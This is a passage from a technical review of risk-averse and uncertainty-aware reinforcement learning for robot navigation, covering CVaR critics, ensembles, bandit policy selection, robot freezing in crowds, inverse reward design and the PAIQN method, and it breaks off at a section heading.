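The rule beat the best fixed level by three percentage points, which could be chance, and by one point in an easier test with fewer obstacles and whirlpools. Replacing a mean-only critic with a risk-neutral distributional one added 15 points, so here, too, much of the gain came without any risk aversion.

The boat with α = 0.25 had the fewest failures of other kinds but left the area on 29% of its runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. The training set-up probably contributed, because the reward had no penalty for leaving and training episodes did not end at a boundary. The critic therefore could not learn that leaving was a failure, and a lower α gave the boat more incentive to move away from every obstacle. The distance rule avoids the problem by making the boat risk-neutral as soon as it is in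 open water.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the harder test with five separately trained networks. The rule lowered the average collision rate from 21.9% to 15.4% and raised average success from 65% to 71%. But success rates had a standard deviation of 23 points between networks, far larger than the 6-point gain from the rule. On average, 13% of runs timed out, with a standard deviation of 29 points. These figures would fit four networks that almost never timed out and a fifth that timed out on about two thirds of its runs. Timeouts were just as common with the rule, so it did not help such a network.

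Zhang and colleagues also changed how the critic learns. A quantile critic tends to lose the tails of its distribution as it learns from its own estimates, so their correction pushes the upper and lower quantiles apart during training without changing their average. With this correction and no risk aversion, the boat's success rate rose to 83% and the standard deviation fell to about one point. Adding the distance rule raised success to 86% and reduced collisions from 16.5% to 14.2%, a smaller improvement than the correction gave.

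Distance is also a crude measure of danger. A boat drifting close past a pier in still water is quite safe, while one in a fast current may be in trouble 12 metres away. The rule would work badly at the doorway, because a robot can't go through without coming near the frame. A robot with a precise estimate would set off for the doorway and turn back 1.2 metres from the frame, where α falls below 0.12, assuming the detour was still worth 5 from there.

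### Learning the mapping

The drone and the boat both use a hand-written mapping to set the risk level. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) criticises such mappings and replaces them. *DiffCVaR* learns the mapping during training. Its policy outputs a preferred command, a risk level for each of the three nearest obstacles and an extra safety margin around each one. A small optimisation program then finds the command closest to the preferred one that satisfies a CVaR constraint for every obstacle. The reward signal can pass back through this program, so the policy learns which risk levels lead to good runs.

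The risk levels here limit the chance of violating a safety condition rather than weighting the return. They must add up to at most 0.5, so the policy mostly decides which obstacle deserves the most caution. In a simulated crowd of 20, with learned safety margins in both cases, learning the levels instead of fixing them raised the success rate from 92.0% to 97.0% and reduced collisions from 7.6% to 2.6%, but trips took about 11% longer. An earlier method that adjusts the level by a hand-written rule reached the goal in 52.0% of runs, slightly less than the 54.6% for a similar controller with a fixed level. Both versions with learned margins used the exact distribution of each pedestrian's movements from the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

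### Choosing a policy by the reward it earns

A robot can try several degrees of caution and keep the one that works, without measuring uncertainty. Zeng and Dixit (2025) did this with a four-legged robot in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They trained a separate policy for each of five risk levels. Each policy maximises its expected return under the constraint that its CVaR stays above a threshold. The threshold follows the policy's value at risk, which is never lower than its CVaR, so training keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst runs. They also trained a sixth, risk-neutral policy with the standard algorithm PPO.

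All the policies learned on flat ground. Zeng and Dixit then tested them in eight simulated environments that differed from it:

| Change from training | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the velocity reading | α = 0.05 |
| Commands to the joints delayed by 0.05 seconds | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground, with height differences up to 10 cm | low α |
| Random pushes every 5 seconds | low α |
| Random friction | α = 0.25 |
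| Outdated observations 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Random strength of the joint controllers | risk-neutral |
| A slope of 20 degrees | risk-neutral |

With drifting velocity readings and delayed commands, the policy with α = 0.05 earned almost twice the risk-neutral policy's return, both on average and in the worst cases. In the last two environments, which were the closest to training, caution only reduced reward. No single risk level was best in every environment, and the robot can't tell in advance which kind it is about to enter.

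Zeng and Dixit therefore treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The robot first runs each policy for a short episode and records the reward. After that, it always runs the policy with the highest value of

U = m + √(2vL/N) + 3RL/N

where m and v are the mean and variance of the rewards that the policy has earned so far, N is the number of times the robot has run it, R is the range of possible rewards, and L is a term that grows slowly with the number of episodes. The last two terms are large for a policy with few trials, so it gets another chance. As N grows they shrink, and the choice depends more and more on the mean.

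On a real robot, they compared three of the policies on a ramp and on turf with 11-centimetre cones hidden underneath. On the turf, the robot succeeded if it stayed upright for 80 seconds while following commands.

| Policy | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Turf: success | Turf: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
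| Risk-neutral | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

The reported 15 trials per policy cannot give a rate of exactly 55% or 70%, so the percentages are approximate at best. The bandit settled on α = 0.25 on the ramp and the risk-neutral policy on flat ground, each within about two minutes. These policies had the highest reward.

On the turf, the bandit wrongly ruled out α = 0.05, which stayed upright most often, and divided its time between the other two policies. Zeng and Dixit explain that the bandit uses only the training reward and so overlooks a safer policy that earns less. The length of its episodes probably matters too. The policy with α = 0.05 lasted 77 seconds on average, and the others 59 and 64. Multiplying these times by the reward per second gives roughly 78 points per trial for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for the risk-neutral policy. The most cautious policy was therefore the best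 over a whole trial even by the ordinary reward, but a short episode leaves out most of the reward the robot loses by falling.

The bandit selects policies by mean reward, a risk-neutral criterion, so it doesn't turn uncertainty into a preference as the drone's and the boat's rules do. Here α only labels policies that cope with different kinds of trouble. The robot also has to try the policies to learn which ones make it fall. Zeng and Dixit add that the method assumes stable average rewards, so it can learn that a slope calls for a different gait, but two minutes is far too slow to react to a pedestrian who steps out of a doorway.

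## Caution in situations the robot has not learned

Suppose the doorway robot moves to a building where a raised metal sill runs across the doorway, and it met no sills in training. Its distributional critic still outputs a full set of quantiles, because a network produces an output for any input, and those quantiles may all be close to 10. CVaR is then about 10 at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.01, so lowering α does not make the robot more cautious. The adversary in the dual form of CVaR cannot raise the probability of an outcome, such as catching on the sill, if the critic assigns that outcome zero probability.

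The quantile loss corrects the critic only on situations in the training data. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and nothing in training makes the quantiles spread apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) points out the same weakness in networks that predict a mean and a variance, as Fan and colleagues' network does for each laser beam. The robot therefore needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty and a rule for acting on it.

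### Ensembles and dropout

The usual way to get such an estimate is to train several networks on the same problem and measure how much their predictions differ. In *bootstrapping*, each network gets its own dataset, sampled with replacement from the original, so it trains on about 63% of the examples, some of them more than once. The networks also start from different random weights. Their predictions agree on familiar inputs because all the networks were fitted to similar data, but can differ on unfamiliar inputs, where the data doesn't constrain them. At the sill, for example, four of five networks might predict no chance of a collision and the fifth a chance of 0.4. The average is 0.08, as at the original doorway, but the standard deviation is 0.16, whereas at a familiar doorway it would be close to zero.

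*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, normally to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input many times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. It takes less computation to train than an ensemble because it needs only one network, but the passes share most of their weights, and Kahn and colleagues note that dropout underestimates uncertainty. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which ensembles did significantly better than dropout on unfamiliar inputs.

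Neither method helps if the input looks familiar. A laser scanner's beams pass through a clean glass door, so the scan resembles an open corridor and every network may predict a clear path. The networks in an ensemble can also agree without enough data to justify it. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, point to evidence that these networks often converge to similar functions, and that the spread of their predictions can reflect noise in the data more than a shortage of data.

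### Slowing down where the collision model is unsure

Kahn and colleagues wanted a drone and a small car to learn to avoid obstacles by trial and error in the real world. A robot can't learn what leads to a collision without having some, so they tried to make sure that the early ones were slow. Their planner repeats these steps:

1. An ensemble of networks takes a camera image and a candidate sequence of movements. Each network outputs a raw score f, and the logistic function (or sigmoid), L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), would turn that score into a collision probability.
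2. The program runs each network with several dropout patterns and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores.
3. It computes a pessimistic collision probability, P̃ = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f), where λ sets the degree of caution.
4. It gives the candidate a cost equal to the task cost plus P̃ × c × speed², where c is the weight on collisions.
5. The robot carries out the first movement of the cheapest candidate and plans again.

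After each batch of runs, the program retrains the networks on all the data so far.

Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation before the sigmoid because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so networks that disagree there still give similar probabilities. Suppose two networks output −12 and −4. As probabilities these are 0.000006 and 0.018, so their mean plus two standard deviations is only 0.027. The raw scores have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, so adding two standard deviations (λ = 2) gives 0, which the sigmoid converts to a pessimistic probability of 0.5.

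Because the penalty multiplies this probability by the squared speed, a higher probability can make the drone fly more slowly. Suppose the drone loses one point for every metre per second its speed differs from the target of 1.6, the weight c is 1, and the probability is the same at every speed. The drone would then lose the fewest points by flying at 1 metre per second if P̃ = 0.5, and at the full 1.6 if P̃ = 0.027.

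The uncertainty enters only the planner's cost, where an engineer chooses λ by hand, and none of the networks receives it as an input. Epistemic uncertainty would be hard to use as a policy input because training removes it from the situations the robot practises in, so the policy would receive few high values once it had learned to drive. A hand-written cost works at any uncertainty value, but how well it works depends on the engineer's choice of λ.

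In simulation, a drone that ignored uncertainty (λ = 0) came close to its target speed but collided at high speed during training. Higher values of λ made the collisions slower, and very high values also lowered the final speed. To test whether any added caution would work as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 made the drone much safer but far too slow. Weighting collisions more heavily did not make training safer. These results are good evidence that the uncertainty estimate identified particular situations that called for caution, although the simulated world contained only one cylinder.

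The real drone had to fly around one obstacle, using a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. It began with six demonstration flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the drone with λ = 2 collided much less often than the one with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but its final performance on the task was worse. The car learned from about 15 minutes of driving. With λ = 1 it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ = 0, and it drove about as fast. After training, both versions avoided a collision in almost 70% of runs. Kahn and colleagues ran each version of the car experiment only twice, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

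The paper gives two possible explanations for the drone's weaker performance. The planner does not search for better strategies, so it can settle on a poor one, and the uncertainty estimates may have been too high. These problems could reinforce each other, because a robot that is too cautious to enter a situation never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty there.

### Unfamiliar pedestrians

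Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended this approach to a simulated robot that has to avoid a moving pedestrian. It chooses among 11 headings by minimising

cost = λ_v × variance of the collision probability + λ_c × its mean + λ_g × time to goal.

The mean and variance come from five recurrent networks, each run with 20 dropout patterns. This takes 32 milliseconds per decision. Lütjens and colleagues left out the multiplication by speed because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their robot steers away from uncertain areas instead.

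They also raised the weight λ_v from −50,000 to 200 during training, so the robot sought out uncertain actions at first and avoided them later. With a constant weight, training on a difficult layout got stuck at a policy that collided in 80% of runs. Crashes in a simulator damage nothing, whereas Kahn and colleagues needed caution from the start to protect real hardware.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the estimates by corrupting the robot's observations in ways that had not occurred in training. The table shows the variance summed over the 11 headings.

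| Observations of the pedestrian | Summed variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Random noise added | 0.82 |
| Velocity missing | 1.37 |
| One observation in five missing | 1.93 |
| Position missing | 2.41 |

A probability can have a variance of at most 0.25, so the maximum total for 11 headings is 2.75. Without the position, the predictions were therefore split almost evenly between near-certain collision and near-certain safety. In three of the four corrupted conditions, the robot collided less often than one that ignored uncertainty. In the fourth, where observations went missing at random, the two collided about equally often.

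Lütjens and colleagues trained their robot among pedestrians who moved out of its way. When they tested it with pedestrians who did not, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. The same change made the robot that Yao and colleagues trained collide far more often. Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that dropout tends to be overconfident. The second is that an uncooperative pedestrian looks familiar, because a cooperative one some distance away also walks in a straight line. They also calculate the variance after the sigmoid, which may have hidden some disagreement between predictions. If the second explanation is right, a better ensemble would not have helped much, because the observations were familiar and only their consequences had changed.

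### Testing the estimates

An uncertainty estimate can rank situations correctly but have the wrong scale. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two routes with the same predicted outcome, but the scale matters when a planner uses λ to weigh uncertainty against time. According to *UNIQ* (2026), ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but the size of the disagreement depends on the task, so a value of λ that works for one robot may not suit another. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), which predicts where a walking robot's feet will land, uses three networks with 20 dropout patterns each and scales the uncertainty to match the prediction error. This sets the scale only for ground where someone has measured the error.

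Researchers have recently tested such estimates on generalist robot policies, large networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. Many generate a movement by starting from random numbers and shifting them step by step along a learned velocity field. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in a different order. Their score is the squared difference between the two velocity fields, averaged along the path with more weight towards its end. They prove that, for exact velocity fields, this score equals the relative entropy between the two policies' distributions of movements.

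They tested the order by correlating each task's uncertainty with the policy's success rate on it. A perfect ordering would score 1, and their method scored 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 on three different policies. They also used the uncertainty to flag likely failures during a run, with a threshold set from 10 or 20 successful runs. This alarm had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it didn't. The best alternative reached 64%, and guessing gives 50%. The alarm didn't flag 81% of successful runs, so if both figures cover the same runs, it missed about 37% of failures. The extra computation made the policy take about 1.5 times as long to run.

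In October 2026, Keller and colleagues repeated the correlation test on one of the three policies and got a similar result, 0.75. But simply counting the demonstrations of each task in the policy's training data scored 0.82, so a high score on this test mostly shows that a method can recognise which tasks were in the training data. Within a single task, the disagreement score was higher for a failing starting position than for a successful one only about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This was partly because the same starting position often led to success on one run and failure on the next, which no score could predict. But when Keller and colleagues heavily reworded an instruction, the disagreement score rose 95% of the time.

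Keller and colleagues also showed that a second policy may be unnecessary. They measured uncertainty as the distance between the policy's internal representation of a scene and its representations of the training scenes. This method ranked tasks about as well as the ensemble and was up to 50 times as fast.

A robot can handle some unfamiliar situations without trouble, so even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not measure danger. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a method that raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also unusually scattered. For navigation, this suggests that a robot should not slow down just because something, such as a carpet, is new to it.

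### Fast driving with an ensemble of critics

The planners above predict only collisions. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine include epistemic uncertainty in the whole distribution of returns, so a CVaR objective responds to it. They trained a tenth-scale car to drive off-road as fast as possible, which is hard to do safely because the fastest driving brings the car close to rolling over.

Several distributional critics learn independently. Each divides the range of possible returns into fixed bins and predicts a probability for every bin. The program averages these probabilities across the critics, and the actor maximises the CVaR of the combined distribution. At the sill, four critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts a collision with probability 0.4. The combined distribution has a collision probability of 0.08, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −14. Calculating CVaR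 separately for each critic would give 10 four times and −50 once, an average of −2. The combined CVaR is 12 points lower because the critics disagree. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the CVaR of the combined distribution is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs.

The mean of the combined distribution is 5.2, so a risk-neutral robot would cross the sill. Disagreement about a probability does not change the average prediction, so it does not affect a risk-neutral objective.

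They also adjust the critics' training so that predictions are narrow for actions like those the car has taken and wide for actions beyond its current limits. This lowers the CVaR of untried actions without deliberately lowering their mean.

The third part of the method is a set of limits on the actor's commands. The car starts with a low maximum speed, on the assumption that slow driving is safe, and a smooth function maps the commands into the allowed range. With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a command of 1.5 becomes 1.46 and a command of 3 becomes 1.96. During training, the program raises the maximum when this would increase CVaR. Where the critics' predictions for higher speeds differ, CVaR is low and the maximum does not change.

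On a real figure-of-eight course, the car crashed twice during training, both times below 2 metres per second, and averaged 3.32 metres per second. An earlier system based on ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) crashed four times, twice above 2 metres per second, and averaged 2.92 metres per second. These crash counts are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the simulated results are stronger evidence. The table gives rollovers during 250,000 training steps and final speed in metres per second, averaged over five training runs.

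| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| SAC with a separate safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| CVaR with a bell-curve critic | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| Full method | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| Without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
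| Without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

The full method had about a quarter as many rollovers as SAC and ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic with fewer crashes in its data uses less of its capacity to represent them. Removing the epistemic part increased rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. The method without it still achieved about three quarters of the full reduction in rollovers relative to SAC, so most of the benefit came from the other changes. Removing the limits also increased rollovers, mostly early in training, but did not slow the final policy.

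The car's speed and failure rate also depended on the risk level. At about α = 0.1 (0.9 in the paper's notation, which is reversed), the car was faster than a risk-neutral version and failed far less often. At α = 0.05 and below, it became much slower. In one recorded rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger, and CVaR fell sharply while the mean return stayed high.

The method reduces failures but does not eliminate them, and 69 rollovers would be far too many for a full-size vehicle. It also needs a set of actions that are safe from the start. Moving slowly is safe for a small car on open ground, but would not be for an aeroplane.

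Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is safe but slow. Before each action in the real world, their program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. The forecast includes a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble of models. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the safe policy takes over. To encourage exploration, the robot gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A real race car that had to drive around tyres stayed within its safety budget throughout training in all five repetitions and earned roughly twice the reward of the policy it started with.

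Wendl and colleagues prove that the true expected cost stays within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes that the safe policy is in fact safe and that the car's true behaviour always lies within the model's stated uncertainty. An ensemble does not guarantee the second assumption, as the case of the uncooperative pedestrians showed.

### Planning over possible worlds

An ensemble roughly approximates a belief over the ways the world might work. Rigter and colleagues plan with the belief itself, for a simulated car that must cross a map with unknown travel times. Their method shows when it matters that uncertainty is epistemic.

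Suppose the robot is new to a building whose floor is equally likely to grip well, which gives the doorway a collision probability of 0.01, or to be slippery, which gives 0.15. For a single trip, this is the same as a known collision probability of 0.08, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is −14. Over a hundred trips with a known probability of 0.08, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the total return from always using the doorway has a CVaR of about 280. With an unknown floor, the robot faces either about one collision or about 15, and the CVaR is about −110. Both values are below the 500 that a hundred detours would earn.

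The robot can learn from experience whether the floor is slippery. If the probability of a slippery floor starts at 0.5, one collision raises it to 0.94, whereas ten crossings without a collision lower it to 0.18. A good plan takes this learning into account and might have the robot try the doorway a few times before deciding whether to keep using it. Rigter and colleagues make such plans possible by including the history of observations in the state and updating the belief by Bayes' rule after each new observation.

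The program then searches a tree of possible futures with three alternating layers. The robot picks an action, an adversary shifts the outcome probabilities within the limit set by CVaR, and the program draws an outcome at random. The adversary has a continuous range of options, so the program adds them gradually, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose promising ones. It simulates 100,000 futures before the first move and 25,000 before each later one.

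Rigter and colleagues' risk-sensitive method took about 205 seconds of computing per trip on the road map at α = 0.2, compared with 74 seconds for the risk-neutral version. An older method that works through every combination of state, belief and risk level needed 8,621 seconds for a game of six bets, and they could not run it on the road map. Their method has to recompute the belief at every branch, which rules out complicated beliefs, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trip. They suggest using neural networks to guide the search.

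The possible worlds in the planner's belief must also include the true one. If they include only floors with good and poor grip, the planner can never infer that the doorway has a sill, however many times the robot gets stuck. *RACER*'s critics don't need a list of possible worlds, but they change only through further training, while the planner's belief changes as soon as a wheel slips.

### Rewards that leave something out

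All these methods take the reward as given. If the reward omits something harmful, the robot can predict the harmful outcome perfectly and still choose it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target, and the reward covers only these. The test maps also contain lava. A robot that follows the reward exactly as written will drive across the lava if that route is shorter, and more training with the same reward would not change this.

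Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a belief over true rewards. The training maps show how the designer values dirt compared with grass, so the belief about those becomes narrow. They contain no lava, so every possible value for lava explains the written reward equally well and the belief about lava stays wide.

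The robot also needs a risk-averse way to use this belief. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. Its expected value is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward would drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample many possible rewards and judge each cell by the worst of them, which for lava is −10. Choosing the worst case separately for each cell worked better than choosing one worst reward for the whole route, probably because a single sample would have to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

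Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point. Adding the same amount to every option within each sampled reward doesn't affect a choice based on expected reward, but it can change which option has the best worst case if the amount differs between samples. With the starting position as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the average terrain on the training routes as the reference worked best in the tests, perhaps because the test maps were mostly similar to the training maps.

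The robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors had a separate signal for it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers per cell and no lava signal, and the designer fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and target, but the robot still avoided the lava. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier could label lava as the target, and the robot would then not treat it as uncertain.

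The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no such sum would describe what the designer wants. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but a real designer may make the same mistake repeatedly. Its inference requires solving planning problems, which is slow in anything larger than a small grid. A robot that avoids everything its designer never mentioned will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases.

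## When caution makes navigation worse

A risk-averse robot accepts a lower average return to make its worst outcomes less bad, which works only if a safer option exists. Suppose the detour around the narrow doorway is closed, so the robot can either go through or stay put for a return of 0. With the pooled collision probability of 0.08, the doorway's CVaR is 10 − 4.8/α, which is negative for any α below 0.48, so a robot with α = 0.2 never sets off. A robot with α below 0.06 stays put even when its position estimate is sharp and going through would return 9.4 on average.

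The assumption that staying put has a certain return of 0 may also be wrong. A robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block a stretcher. In Lin and colleagues' boat simulator, the current adds to the boat's own velocity, and it runs at 5 to 10 metres per second at the edge of a whirlpool's core, so a boat that cuts its own speed to zero can still drift into an obstacle.

### The freezing robot problem

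*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how many planners classify every way forward as unsafe once a crowded environment becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists.

An obvious possible cause of excessive caution is uncertainty that grows with time. A simple predictor assumes that each pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from random changes. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres per second for velocity, it reaches 1.5 metres for the predicted position after five seconds, and the areas that a few such pedestrians might occupy are enough to fill a corridor. Some researchers therefore built better models of individual walkers or capped the predicted uncertainty.

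Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even if the planner knew everyone's path exactly, a group walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap, and the robot would have to stop or go all the way round. People get through such groups because the others make room. A planner that predicts each person's path independently of the robot's does not account for this. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, the robot hit a wall because it was trying to get out of people's way.

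Trautman's own planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so the predicted paths bend around one another. He tested several planners over 488 runs in the dining hall at busy times. At densities near one person per square metre, his best version did about as well as people driving the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its evasive manoeuvres did not make it safer. Counting on cooperation is also dangerous, because pedestrians may not make way, as happened with Yao and colleagues' robot.

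Strict safety rules can also leave a planner with no valid plan. *CoCoNav* points out that this can happen when the planner has to stay outside every region where a pedestrian might be and those regions are large. Its planner treats the constraints as penalties while searching for a path, then checks the path and an emergency manoeuvre against the full regions before the robot moves.

Learned policies also freeze, and the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes remedies such as predicting where the robot is likely to get stuck and rewarding it for moving on. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They added a smaller penalty for coming close to people and reduced it as more people gathered around the robot, because the penalties summed over a dense crowd could otherwise outweigh any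 reward for progress. They trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a simulated square three metres across and tested with up to 21. In the densest crowd, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs with the adjusted penalty, 80.4% with an unadjusted one and 79.6% with no such penalty. The last two figures varied by about 7 points between random seeds, so the advantage is uncertain. ORCA, a standard geometric method, succeeded in 74.8% of runs and froze more often, even though it received everyone's exact position and velocity.

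### When the worst outcomes look the same

Low risk levels can also prevent a robot from distinguishing good actions from bad ones. Suppose the detour is still closed, but there is a second doorway with a collision probability of 0.4. The expected return is 5.2 for the first doorway and −14 for the second. At α = 0.05, both score −50 because the worst 5% of trips through either doorway all end in collisions, so the robot cannot use this score to choose the safer one. In a real critic, the lowest quantiles are seldom exactly equal, but errors in estimating them can be larger than the true differences between actions. A related problem during training is blindness to success.

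In November 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested a range of risk levels in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. They used Lin and colleagues' boat task, with 150 random layouts for each level of difficulty. Easy layouts had four whirlpools and six obstacles, and hard ones had eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. The table shows success rates. The standard critic is an implicit quantile network trained risk-neutrally, and PAIQN is their method.

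| How the boat chooses actions | Standard, easy | Standard, hard | PAIQN, easy | PAIQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% | 96.7% | 81.3% |
| Risk-neutral, α = 1 | 92.7% | 73.3% | 96.0% | 82.7% |
| α set by obstacle distance | 92.7% | 74.0% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| α set by spread of returns | 89.3% | 65.3% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
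| PAIQN's own rule | not tested | not tested | 97.3% | 86.7% |

With the standard critic, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 cut success in easy layouts by two thirds. Only 1.3% of runs at 0.25 timed out, so about 68% counted as collisions. That figure includes boats that left the area, which the reward in Lin and colleagues' set-up does not penalise, and the paper does not separate these from actual collisions. In the successful runs, the boat seems to have mostly drifted, since it took 83 seconds on average instead of 35 and used about a third as much control effort per second.

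How far the success rate falls probably depends on the particular network. Lin and colleagues' own boat reached the goal in 60% of hard layouts at α = 0.25, compared with 17.3% here.

### A critic trained for a different driver

Part of the problem may be that the critic, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, predicts returns for a boat that will be risk-neutral from the next step on, while the boat actually applies CVaR at every step. Greenberg and colleagues discuss the same mismatch in distributional critics.

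This can make a robot too cautious. Suppose the detour is open again and the robot reaches the turning before the fork, where turning off gives a certain return of 4. A risk-neutral critic scores driving on as if the robot will take the doorway. At α = 0.2 that score is −14, so the robot turns off. But at the fork, the same α would have made it take the detour for a certain return of 5, so it loses a point by avoiding a risk it would not have taken.

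The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Choi and colleagues trained their wheeled robot at the same risk levels they tested, and at α = 0.25 it lost some reward but still worked well. But the PAIQN critic did well at α = 0.5, although its training also ended up almost risk-neutral. Zhang, Chang and colleagues attribute the collapse at α = 0.25 to ignoring three quarters of the predicted returns. Training one boat at α = 0.25 and another at α = 1, then testing both at 0.25, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

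### How PAIQN works

PAIQN stands for preference-augmented implicit quantile networks. It describes a risk preference by the weight each quantile gets when the robot scores an action:

score = Σ w_k Z_k

where Z_k is the k-th of K predicted quantiles and the weights w_k add up to 1. Equal weights give approximately the mean, and CVaR puts all the weight on the lowest quantiles.

During training, the program draws new weights for each decision that is not purely random. After an initial phase, they are

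w_k = (1 − Δ)/K + Δx_k

where the x_k are random weights that also add up to 1, usually with most of the total on a few quantiles. One decision may therefore depend more on the best outcomes and the next more on the worst. The program also uses random weights to choose the next action in the critic's training targets, but it does not reweight the returns in those targets. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that the random weights add an error of at most 2γDΔ to each update of the mean, where D is the range of possible returns. Since Δ shrinks towards zero, this error disappears.

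Δ shrinks so quickly that the boat may get little practice with varied preferences. Δ starts at 5,000, falls to 1 after about 5,000 steps and is about 0.05 after 100,000. If training lasted three million steps, as in Lin and colleagues' work, the boat was still choosing about two thirds of its actions at random at the 100,000-step mark. The random weights could still have influenced the critic through its early training targets.

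At run time, the random weights are gone and the robot repeats three steps:

1. The critic predicts 64 quantiles of the return for each action.
2. For each action, the program finds the weights that give the lowest score, subject to Σ w_k ln(64w_k) ≤ ρ. The sum is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between these weights and equal ones.
3. The robot takes the action whose lowest score is highest.

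The worst weights are proportional to e^(−λZ_k), and the program finds the λ that just meets the fixed limit ρ. This adds about 12 milliseconds. The adversary in the entropic value follows a similar rule, but with a penalty for each change instead of a fixed limit.

The rule gives every quantile some weight, so it can distinguish the two doorways, which CVaR at 0.05 could not. With the boat's setting of ρ = 0.005, the adversary can raise the first doorway's collision probability from 0.08 to about 0.11 and the second's from 0.40 to about 0.45. The doorways then score 3.5 and −17.

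The rule is only slightly risk-averse at this setting. For small ρ, the score is close to the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations, so here it subtracts about 0.1 standard deviations. At the original doorway, CVaR with α of about 0.74 would give the same score.

### What PAIQN achieved

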